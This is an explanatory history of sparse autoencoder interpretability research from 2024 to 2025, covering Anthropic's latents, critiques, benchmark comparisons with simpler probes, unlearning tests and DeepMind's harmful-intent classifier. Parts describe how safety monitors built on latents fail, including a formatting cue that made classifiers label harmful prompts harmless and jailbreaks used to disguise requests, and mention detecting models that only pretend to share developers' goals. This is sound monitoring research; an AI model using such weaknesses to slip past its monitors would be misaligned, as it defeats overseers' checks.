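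Anthropic reported that its autoencoders had no latent for many concepts Claude knew. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but only about 60% of them had a latent even in the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion words would need an autoencoder with about a billion working latents. The largest one had 34 million, of which only about 12 million were ever active. The team thought the full set of latents was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set it had found, and that finding every latent in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

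The reconstructions were also incomplete, explaining at least 65% of the variance in the activations and leaving up to 35% unexplained. However, an autoencoder can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. The team gave the example of New York City, for which it could combine one latent for large cities that aren't capitals with another for places in New York state.

The team still had no principled way to judge an autoencoder. When it tried a different sparsity penalty to reduce the shrinkage of latent values, its usual metrics improved but the latents became harder to interpret, and it did not know why.

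The team could measure how often a latent's description fitted the text that activated it, but found it harder to measure how reliably a latent was active on text that fitted its description. The Golden Gate Bridge latent passed a simple check of this reliability on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This gap also affects any attempt to use latents as alarms. A monitor for harmful requests needs this reliability above all, since missing a request is the more serious mistake.

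Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* post "The Next Five Hurdles" listed three obstacles that did not come from the size of the autoencoder, along with the missing latents and the difficulty of making sense of millions of parts at once. A concept may be spread over several layers, so that no autoencoder trained on a single layer can recover it properly. Attention heads may store many overlapping functions. Superposition may also leave meaningless connections between concepts that obscure the real ones. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs were partly an attempt to deal with concepts spread over several layers.

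The team also warned readers not to infer too much about safety from its latents for deception and power-seeking. When Anthropic reissued the work as a paper in 2026, it put the main limitations in the abstract, including the lack of "rigorous methods" for testing whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Casper's criticism and the replies to it

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had long argued that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness on engineering problems. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do, with a probability for each. On the day the paper appeared later that month, he concluded that Anthropic had done three of the ten. It had done everything he rated as likely and nothing he rated as unlikely.

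He nevertheless wrote that the work had "underperformed" his expectations, and calculated a score of −0.74. Each thing the team achieved added 1 − p points, where p was the probability he had given it, and each thing it didn't achieve subtracted p points. The score is therefore the number of things achieved minus the number he had expected, so he had expected about 3.7 and seen 3. His complaint depended less on this small gap than on which items were missing.

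Casper accepted that the team had identified latents relevant to safety, and counted that as a proof of concept. The main gap was that the team had not shown that an autoencoder could remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing techniques could. He described the results as illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept" that were useful to science but could not yet help an engineer choose a tool.

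He also objected to how Anthropic presented the work. He thought statements such as "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" were too sweeping, and that the team had neglected earlier research on how interpretability results can mislead. He worried that "safety washing", the use of safety as publicity, explained the company's approach better than practical safety work did. As evidence of harm, he cited a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the problem of AI being a black box.

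One of several readers who replied agreed with most of the criticism but thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written. Anthropic's Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and the team had written that it might not be measuring what it cared about. Casper called the objection basically fair, but still thought that broad claims contributed to the misunderstanding and that researchers should write with possible misuse in mind.

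Other replies defended the choice of experiments. One reader argued that knowing whether the method works on a large model is important in itself, and that only the company that owns such a model can find out, while outsiders can run many of the other tests. Another asked whether the steering examples didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had chosen the demonstrations after seeing which latents it had. He said a fair test would start with a fixed list of changes to make to the model, then compare autoencoders with fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other editing methods. He admitted that this comparison would be awkward, because an autoencoder needs a lot of computing power before it can make any edits.

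Casper's argument about baselines was stronger, since Anthropic's team had said that it had not rigorously compared its latents with other steering methods. The charge of safety washing is a claim about motives, and the paper's long list of limitations is evidence against it. Anthropic's public claims were stronger than its technical ones, but the team had also published reasons to doubt them.

### Latents as bioweapons classifiers, October 2024

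Five months later, part of Anthropic's team tested latents on a practical task. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts related to biological weapons from harmless ones. Trenton Bricken was the lead author of both this paper and the October 2023 one. The team noted that many of the hoped-for benefits of latents had not yet appeared, and wanted to know whether a classifier built on latents could beat one built on raw activations, or at least be easier to understand.

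Both classifiers were logistic regressions on activations from the middle layer of a model. The team used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the autoencoder for Sonnet had a million latents. Most of the training and test prompts were synthetic, but people wrote the prompts in one test set. The team also added biology text to the training data so that the autoencoders would learn more detailed latents for the subject.

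The model produces a separate list of activations for each word in a prompt, but the classifier needs a single list. The simplest method is to use only the activations at the last token (the final word or word fragment), because by then the model can have gathered information from the rest of the prompt. The other method, max-pooling, takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. For example, if a hypothetical latent for diseases had the values 0, 7, 0 and 0 over four words, the last-token method would record 0 and max-pooling would record 7.

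The choice between max-pooling and the last-token method made a large difference. With max-pooling, latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic test sets. On the human-written prompts, the last-token method worked better, and with Sonnet, raw activations were slightly ahead of latents. The team was not sure why, but suggested that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and so more opportunities to fit peculiarities of the synthetic data. The human-written prompts are the closest in the study to what a deployed monitor would see, so the small loss there matters more than the small gains on the synthetic sets.

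The best result for latents came from a harder test, in which the team translated one of the synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. The classifier on latents scored an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations. The gap was larger than on the untranslated prompts, which fits the idea that a latent represents a concept regardless of language. The team also found a harmless question about pneumonia that the raw-activation classifier labelled differently when it was written in text-message shorthand, while the latent classifier labelled both versions harmless.

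These figures come from one dataset and from an autoencoder trained on a mixture that was 90% biology text. The team had trained its autoencoders with this task in mind and still needed labelled examples for the classifier, which weakens the argument that an autoencoder can be trained once and then reused. Over the next few months, probing studies tested, among other things, whether the advantage on unfamiliar data holds more generally.

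Latents helped most in finding a flaw in the data. By reading the latents that the classifier relied on, the team found one that pushed strongly towards "harmless" and responded to a formatting cue unrelated to danger. This latent was active on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned a pattern that was real in its training data but would not hold outside it. When the team removed the latent and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets, where the pattern was useful, and stayed about the same on the human-written prompts.

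The team then took 300 harmful prompts and made three versions of each with the cue added. The classifier on latents now labeled almost all of these 900 prompts harmless, as did the classifier on raw activations, which had learned the same shortcut. As a comparison, the team looked for suspicious phrases using the raw activations with the most weight in the second classifier, but those phrases barely affected either classifier.

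This is fairly good evidence that latents can expose a problem that raw activations hide, and it comes closer to Casper's demand for a competitive use than anything in the May announcement. The comparison was still limited, because the team argued that older methods that count words miss abstract patterns but reported no test of them. Those methods might well find a cue that appears in stock phrases.

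The team also trained a classifier on only the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifiers trained on latents or on the full activations. When classifiers on latents did worse than those on raw activations, adding the residual classifier's output closed the gap. Either the autoencoder was leaving out a lot of information about harmfulness, or the same information was present in both the reconstruction and the residual.

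The team favoured the second explanation, though it did not test it, and attributed the copies to shrinkage. In the invented example from the introduction, the activations were (3, 4) and the right value for latent C was 5. If the sparsity penalty reduces C to 4.95, the autoencoder rebuilds (2.97, 3.96) and leaves (0.03, 0.04). That remainder is tiny, but it points exactly in C's direction, and a classifier can give it a large weight. If the explanation is right, a strong result from the residual doesn't prove that the autoencoder missed the concept.

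Decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions, performed worse than logistic regression, but they performed better on latents than on raw activations. A person could read a small tree at a glance because each question was whether a particular latent was active. The latents worked properly only if the data for the language model, the autoencoder and the classifier all marked the speakers in a conversation the same way.

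Bricken and colleagues concluded that latents add "significant complexity" and that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when performance matters most. They published this in the lab-meeting style of *Circuits Updates* and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The update came a year after Anthropic had listed monitoring among the uses of latents and five months after the announcement about Sonnet. Outsiders could apply the same design to open models but could not repeat the Sonnet experiments, because Anthropic does not release that model's weights.

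### Steering away from bias, October 2024

Anthropic's other test that month, *Evaluating Feature Steering*, examined the method behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with latents related to social bias, then scored it on multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes and on exams of general ability.

Moderate steering could change the bias scores without much damage to the exam results. Stronger steering reduced the model's ability, sometimes until the model was unusable. The most striking demonstrations of May 2024 used large steering values, so they are a poor guide to how the method would work in a product.

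A latent that the researchers had chosen because it responded to text about one kind of bias could also change the scores for other kinds. One latent, associated with neutrality, lowered most of the bias scores with little loss of capability. But the researchers had picked their latents by the text that activated them, and this did not reliably predict what the latents would do when turned up or down. Conmy and Nanda had run into the same problem six months earlier, when steering a much smaller model toward the topic of weddings.

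## October 2024 to February 2025: sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

Anthropic's October 2024 classifier test covered one subject, biological weapons. That autumn, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT tried the same idea on dozens of subjects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed the project and supervised it through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped mentor it. Nanda and Rajamanoharan had spent much of the year improving sparse autoencoders, and the team wanted the method to do well.

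### The favourable post of November 2024

The four posted their first results in November 2024, after a two-week research sprint. They built SAE probes for more than 60 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting spam, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and telling ChatGPT's writing from a person's. The language model was Gemma 2 9B, and the sparse autoencoder, which had about a million latents, came from Gemma Scope, a large public collection that Google DeepMind had released in August. Each probe used 100 latents, and the team compared it with the best of five ordinary methods trained on raw activations.

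They hoped SAE probes would have an advantage where examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. With plenty of clean data, they expected a probe on the raw activations to do at least as well, because an SAE discards some information.

The results seemed to support this. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of task and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When the team flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the tasks, and the figure rose above 60% with more labels flipped. The team found no advantage on out-of-distribution data or when one class was much rarer than the other. It said in the post's title that SAE probes were good for something, and concluded that they were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

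Except with very noisy labels, SAE probes still lost or tied most of the time. The favourable conclusion relied on the assumption that winning some of the time makes them worth having, but that is true only if people can tell beforehand when they will win.

### A stricter procedure, February 2025

Three months later, on 23 February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published the full paper on 113 datasets. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) wrote that their results were "now substantially more negative". They put the same words at the top of the November post and changed its title, but left the original text below.

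The most important change was in how they chose between methods. In November, they had picked the best baseline for each task by its score on the test data, which made the baselines look stronger than they would be in practice. But they had also chosen their SAE because it beat the baselines most often on the test data. Nobody building a real classifier can choose this way, since the test data stand for cases that haven't happened yet. The paper replaced this with a procedure the team called the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow:

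1. Train the five ordinary methods on a dataset, trying ten settings for each. The methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.
2. Score them on validation data, which are examples held back from training but separate from the test set, and keep the method with the highest AUROC.
3. Record that method's AUROC on the test set.
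4. Add SAE probes to the choices and repeat.

The change in the test score measures how much SAE probes help someone who has to choose a method in advance. As an invented example, suppose a baseline scores 0.90 on one dataset and 0.80 on another, while an SAE probe scores 0.85 and 0.84. The SAE probe wins half the time. Someone who always chose the better method would average 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the baseline alone. But someone who chose the worse method both times would average 0.825, which is lower than the baseline alone.

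Kantamneni and Engels reported that sparse autoencoders initially beat simpler methods on some very noisy datasets. When they had to choose between the methods by validation score, they couldn't reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the early wins were probably due to chance.

### Four difficult conditions

The team first tested SAE probes with up to 1,024 balanced training examples. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. They expected this, and designed four harder conditions to bring out any advantage:

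- **Scarce data:** 20 training-set sizes, from 2 examples to 1,024.
- **Class imbalance:** 19 mixtures, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** training sets in which the team had flipped between none and half of the labels, with a clean test set.
- **Distribution shift:** eight datasets with 300 test examples of a different kind, for instance in another language, or about cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

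SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets at a given training-set size or class balance, but the average test score did not improve at any size or balance.

The procedure can't work with flipped labels because the validation labels are wrong too, so the team compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 of its SAE's 16,000 latents. The SAE probe struggled more as the share of wrong labels grew, whereas in November its apparent advantage had grown. The two experiments used SAEs of very different sizes and probes with different forms of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), which might explain part of the reversal.

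The procedure could understate the value of SAE probes in two ways. It picked the SAE probe whenever one tied with a baseline on validation score, which would lower the average if the SAE probe was the worse choice. Such ties were common with tiny training sets, where most methods scored perfectly. Adding several SAE probes also gave more chances for one to score well on validation by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues raised the second problem themselves and responded by comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on the test data. The baselines were still ahead on average in every condition. The team had also used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which slightly favored the SAE probes.

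The distribution-shift results are the most relevant to safety monitoring, and the team investigated why SAE probes did worse there than logistic regression. The probes may have relied on irrelevant latents, so the team had one language model describe each of the top eight latents for a task and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then dropped the least relevant latents. On two tasks this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. On a third, identifying politicians, the probe did better with all eight latents.

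The other possibility was that relevant latents don't generalise. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the team translated the text into French. It was most active on the English phrase, less active on translations into other languages, and inactive on the French translation. The latent described as "mentions of living rooms" was closer to a detector for an English phrase.

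Anthropic had found the opposite four months earlier, when latents beat raw activations on translated prompts. The later team attributed the failure on its own translated tasks to Google DeepMind's training data for the Gemma SAEs, which was mainly in English. That seems plausible, and it means that anyone planning to use latents on text in other languages would have to test the particular SAE, since neither result can be assumed to hold for others.

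The team repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that other researchers had trained, and again found no gain from SAE probes with ordinary, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. They did not repeat the distribution shift tests. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, four of them co-written by Nanda. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers had mostly judged these designs by how well they reconstructed activations with few active latents, so a year of progress on that measure had brought little or no improvement in probing.

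### Apparent advantages that simpler methods matched

In November, the team had been most excited about using SAE probes to find flaws in datasets, as Anthropic had done in October. Two of the team's examples looked convincing.

One was CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent that was active on ungrammatical text predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The team asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Human judges had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check by CoLA's creators, so some of the 25% probably reflects mistakes by the language models.

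The other dataset mixed text by people with text by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it activated mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about writing style.

The team was able to do the same without an SAE in both cases. An ordinary logistic regression trained on CoLA also classified some sentences labelled as grammatical as ungrammatical with high confidence, including the one about tobacco. For the ChatGPT dataset, Nanda suggested running the logistic regression classifier over millions of words of unrelated text to see what scored highest. The top-scoring text was nearly all punctuation.

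In October, Anthropic had tried to find its formatting cue without latents by starting from individual activations. A single activation usually has no clear meaning, so phrases found this way may not be very informative about the classifier. Nanda suggested using the classifier's total score, which is what needs explaining. Nobody has published a test of whether his method would have found Anthropic's cue, but it is a fairer baseline than the one Anthropic used.

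SAEs still had some advantages. Kantamneni and Engels found the flaws much faster with latents, because Neuronpedia, a public website, already had descriptions and examples for them. They also expected the simpler check to miss a misleading pattern if it was only the second or third most important thing a classifier relied on. On the CoLA sentences where the language models disagreed with the labels, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression. But all the classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labeled ones. Its advantage was that it had not learned from the wrong labels, which helps only if you already suspect there are many.

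The last apparent advantage of SAE probes came from using every word in a text. In the main tests, which used activations at the last word only, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. When the team switched to max-pooling over all words on 60 randomly chosen datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%. Max-pooling had earlier given Anthropic's latents a slight advantage on the company's synthetic data.

Anthropic had max-pooled its raw activations too, so the comparison looked fair. But taking the highest value of each raw activation separately mixes numbers from different words, and since a single activation usually has no meaning of its own, the result makes little sense. The team confirmed that it works poorly and built a better baseline, which learns two directions, q and v. The first determines how much attention to pay to each word, and the second scores the words for the concept:

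score = Σ (weight of word t) × (xₜ · v), where the weights are softmax(xₜ · q)

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose three words have q-values of 0, 2 and 0, and scores for the concept of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Their weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the weighted total is about 0.74, whereas a probe on the last word alone would give only 0.2. With this baseline among the choices, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

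Kantamneni and colleagues gave two possible explanations for Anthropic's better results. Anthropic had used only one dataset, which might be among the few where SAE probes win, or its baseline might have been too weak. They couldn't check which was right without Anthropic's data. They generally advised putting as much effort into the baseline as into the new method, because on several occasions a promising SAE result had disappeared when they tried properly to match it with a baseline.

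### Whether a perfect SAE would pass

One reader of the February post argued that even an ideal SAE, with every latent matching a concept the model uses, might lose this test. The team used one layer of the model for all tasks, and a concept might be missing from that layer but easy to find at another. The model might not clearly represent some concepts at any layer, such as whether one statement follows from another. Other concepts might need more latents than the probe was allowed. In each case, a probe on raw activations could still score decently by combining many weak clues.

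In a reply, the team conceded that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering unknown concepts. They also accepted that using a single layer probably favoured ordinary probes, but doubted that this made a big difference. They had similarly acknowledged in the paper that even a perfect set of directions might give only a mild advantage in probing.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the paper as proof that latents fail to match a model's concepts. It helps less if someone wants to monitor a model, because they can't choose only the concepts the model represents neatly. Kantamneni and colleagues called their study a single rigorous data point and said it was not a wholesale critique of SAEs.

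The result was easy to check because the models, SAEs and code were public. The paper passed peer review for ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2025. The team's benchmark is also available as a software package, *sae probes*, so other researchers can run it on different models. The correction came three months after the team's own favourable post and ten months after the gated SAE paper that Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote in April 2024. Turning a two-week project into a paper, along with Nanda's suggestions for simpler checks, prompted the correction.

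### Two more tests by SAE developers

Arthur Conmy, who had co-written Gemma Scope and the April 2024 note on steering toward anger and weddings, supervised a test of whether SAEs could remove dangerous knowledge from a model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used two small Gemma models and 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One model answered 44% of them correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, the team kept only the questions a model got right in all 24 orders of the four answers, which left 172 for that model.

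Setting a concept's latent to zero, the obvious way to remove the concept, had no effect. In one case, the question was about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. The team then set the latent to a negative value whenever it became active. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%, and it answered incorrectly for 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. Latents are never negative in normal operation, so this intervention pushes the model into a state that ordinary text would not produce, which is closer to strong steering than to deleting a fact.

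The researchers compared this with RMU, which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while leaving those on ordinary text mostly unchanged. Intervening on 10 to 20 SAE latents at once could lower the biology score about as much as RMU did. The SAE method did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as US history and geography, but less to its predictions on ordinary web text.

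A control experiment gave mixed evidence on whether the latents' directions mattered. The team still used the latents to detect biology text but pushed the activations in a random direction instead of each latent's own. Unlearning became much less effective on the newer of the two Gemma models but worked just as well on the older one. This suggests that the SAE was only detecting the subject in the older model, and that any large disturbance to the activations would have worked.

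The questions were also flawed. The older model could pick the right answer to 39 of its 172 questions without seeing the question, so the team was partly trying to remove skill at guessing multiple-choice answers.

Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or their way of intervening would need a large change to succeed. They published in October 2024, two months after Gemma Scope and six months after Conmy's first public work on SAEs for steering. Others could reuse the public Gemma SAEs and the team's training code, and researchers later built the set-up into SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind cited this reuse as a benefit of trying such tasks even when the SAE fails. The question remains unsettled, because *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claimed success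 for a conditional version of the technique five months after Farrell's paper.

SAEs did outperform simpler methods in one test from this period. In December 2024, Adam Karvonen, who had worked on a new SAE design and on SAEBench, and three colleagues at the company Tilde Research reported using SAEs on a problem from another company, Benchify. Benchify used language models to write software tests and wanted them to stop using regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, but the models kept using them. Tilde's team used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and then steer it away.

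In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks called Tilde's use of SAEs to block regular expressions the first known use of SAEs on a problem found in the wild, if the result held up. He noted that Benchify had already tried better prompts and having a second model rewrite the answers. Tilde had also compared its latents with directions from supervised probes that used datasets the researchers had put together. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AxBench* that the SAE method was Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative in the comparison blocked regular expressions better without doing more damage elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues also accepted the result, and pointed out that the team had few labelled examples, the situation where SAEs ought to help most.

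Several things limit how far this result generalises. The SAEs were specialised for the task. According to *sieve coding*, the Tilde Research page that accompanies the released SAEs, the team trained them on a billion words and word fragments of Python code and related instructions, which took only about nine hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip. Regular expressions are also unusually easy to recognise. Readers suggested a simpler fix, in which ordinary software detects a regular expression in the output and makes the model rewrite that line. One of the Tilde authors thought a version of this was a reasonable baseline, though it would take a lot of computation. Benchify had not put the SAE method into production because it was prioritising other parts of its product.

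The strongest positive result came from one narrow task and lacked a comparison with an obvious alternative. But it shows that SAEs can be competitive when the concept is common in their training data and someone needs to act on it only at particular moments.

### AxBench, a test by outsiders

AxBench, published in January 2025, came from eight researchers who had no SAE work of their own to defend. Seven of the eight were at Stanford, and two of them, Jing Huang and Atticus Geiger, had led the 2023 audit of OpenAI's neuron explanations. They did have an interest in the outcome, since the paper also introduced their own competing method, ReFT-r1.

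Wu and colleagues wanted to compare many ways of controlling and reading a model on the same concepts, so they took the concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that included it, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary texts that didn't have to. Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, half of which included the concept, and each set of 144 cost less than a cent.

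In the detection test, each method had to separate texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. The team made this harder by adding texts that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept like "river banks" (an invented example), these would be texts about banks that lend money.

In the steering test, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The team combined these with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any criterion gives 0 overall, so a model that talks constantly about the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. The team tried several steering strengths for each method on five instructions, then scored the best strength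 on five others.

For steering, asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 was the only method acting on activations that came close. For detection, difference-in-means was among the best methods and one of the simplest. It uses the same kind of subtraction between positive and negative examples that Anthropic had used as a baseline in May 2024. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 on both tests, and the team called them "not competitive".

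Anthropic's directions had mostly failed to steer Claude, but the team had computed them from only one or a few examples. With 72 positive and 72 negative examples, the same technique outperformed SAEs, although on much smaller models. This supports Anthropic's caution at the time that its baseline was weak, and it suggests that latents lose their advantage over such directions when the directions are computed from a cent's worth of examples.

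AxBench took each concept from a latent's description, so SAEs nominally had a latent for every concept. But if a description was wrong, the team tested the latent on a concept it didn't represent, which made the comparison less fair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found a Gemma Scope latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". Some of the gap in AxBench may therefore come from bad descriptions. People who want to use an SAE usually find latents through these descriptions, though, so they would face the same problem.

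SAEs also had no labelled examples to learn from, unlike the methods they were compared with. This matters to anyone who values SAEs for finding concepts without supervision, but AxBench started from a list of concepts that people might want to detect or steer, and examples of those are easy to get. The team released its data and learned directions, so other researchers could rerun the comparison with better SAEs or better descriptions.

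### How few failures had reached print

Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Apart from the then very recent AxBench, they knew of only two, the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues and a September 2024 study by Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger, which found that SAE latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating different facts about places. Kantamneni's team counted three positive results on practical tasks, including Tilde's, and noted that each had studied a single example with baselines of varying quality.

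Such a short list could mean that few people had run these tests, or that people had run them and not published the failures. The paper doesn't show which. The team's own negative result might have gone unreported, because its first post was favourable and it found the problems only when it went back to look for stronger baselines. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that this was discouraging because they had really wanted SAEs to win, and that they came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution in itself.

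## March 2025: DeepMind's test on detecting harmful intent

While Kantamneni and colleagues worked with 113 datasets, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, concentrated on a single safety task, recognising when someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse at this than linear probes. They published the result in a post of informal notes that they had not considered a good fit for a paper.

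Seven of the post's eight authors had also worked on the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gemma Scope* that the collection took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020. They called SAEs promising and hoped they would help with tasks like fixing hallucinations and preventing AI agents from deceiving people. They also called SAEs an immature technique that researchers had yet to validate properly or work out how to apply to real tasks. The test on harmful intent was an attempt to validate SAEs and apply them to a real task.

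### The task and the prediction

The team had spent much of its effort on SAEs and had no direct way to tell how well they worked. It no longer believed that SAEs in their current form would find the one true set of concepts inside a model, and it doubted that such a set exists. Imperfect SAEs could still be valuable if they helped researchers find out, for example, whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. But the team reasoned that if SAEs were going to be that useful, they should already make something possible that simpler methods don't.

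So the team looked for a downstream task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. The team would have taken it as a good sign if an SAE came close to a well-built baseline while doing something clearly different, even if it didn't beat the baseline.

The DeepMind team chose to train a classifier for harmful intent that keeps working out of distribution. A prompt counts as harmful if the user asks for something harmful or for help in causing harm. The label doesn't depend on the model's answer, so a request is still harmful if a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) gets the model to comply.

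On prompts like those in the training set, Smith and colleagues did not expect SAE probes to beat a dense probe, which learns directly from the labels. They thought SAE probes might do better out of distribution, because a probe limited to a few latents is less able to pick up faint cues that happen to accompany harmful prompts in one dataset.

### The prompts

For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The out-of-distribution set came from AdvBench, a second public list of harmful requests; a benchmark of toxic-looking prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake; and an internal chat training set.

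The team then made the task harder in two ways. It added jailbreaks to harmful requests so they no longer looked harmful, and it wrapped some prompts in an instruction that made them innocent, such as asking how many words a dangerous request contains.

The OOD set used alterations that the probes had never seen:

- **Training:** four jailbreaks, mostly of the role-play kind plus one string of characters optimised to defeat refusals; and two innocent tasks, counting the words in a text and ignoring one item in a numbered list.
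- **OOD:** two other jailbreaks; and two other innocent tasks, repeating a text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words.

When jailbreaks came in a range of strengths, the team put the weaker ones in the training set. It ended up with 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples.

### How the probes read the model

The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, which Google had tuned to follow instructions. The model has 42 layers, and the team got its most reliable results from layer 20. For that layer, Lieberum and colleagues had released SAEs with about 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

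Unlike standard SAEs, these give each latent its own threshold, setting any value below it to zero and leaving larger values unchanged. Their sparsity penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whereas the standard penalty adds up the latents' values. Making an active latent smaller doesn't reduce this penalty, so the penalty doesn't cause the shrinkage that distorted earlier SAEs.

To turn a whole prompt into one list of numbers, the team tried both max-pooling, which had helped Anthropic's latents on synthetic prompts, and reading the activations at one fixed position. Max-pooling was generally best, but reading the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. The team suggested that the model gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at that marker, which would leave little for max-pooling to add.

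For probes on k latents, the team chose the latents in two ways. The first, used by Kantamneni and colleagues, ranks latents by how much their average values differ between harmful and harmless training prompts. The second uses a logistic regression with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The team adjusted the penalty until about k latents had nonzero weights, then trained a new classifier on those latents without the penalty.

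Ranking latents by average difference and choosing them by penalised regression can give different selections. In an invented example, latents A and B both respond to violence, with average differences of 3.0 and 2.8, and latent C responds to drugs, with a difference of 1.5. For k = 2, ranking picks A and B, so the probe misses requests about drugs. The regression would tend to pick A and C, because B adds almost nothing once A is included. In the experiment, the two methods gave similar results, so a poor choice of latents probably doesn't explain the outcome.

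### The dense probe's score and the gap

The dense probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution. The team had considered harmful intent a complex concept and was surprised that such a simple classifier could detect it so well.

Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit the training set. With more latents (the team tried up to 50), SAE probes became nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. Contrary to the team's prediction, they did worse out of distribution, while the dense probe still performed well.

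Smith and colleagues gave two accounts of how many latents a probe needed. In the summary at the top of their post, they wrote that about 20 were enough to fit the training set, but that these probes were "distinctly worse" out of distribution. In the body, they wrote that probes with five or more latents largely closed the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap generally remained. Both can be true if five latents come close and 20 fit fully, but they give different impressions of how badly the method failed. The team plotted these scores without tabulating them, though it gave exact figures for a related experiment on reconstructions.

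### Attempts to rescue the SAEs

Before accepting the disappointing scores, the team considered whether the SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but on pretraining text formatted as user messages, never on the model's own conversations. They might therefore lack latents for things that come up mainly in chat.

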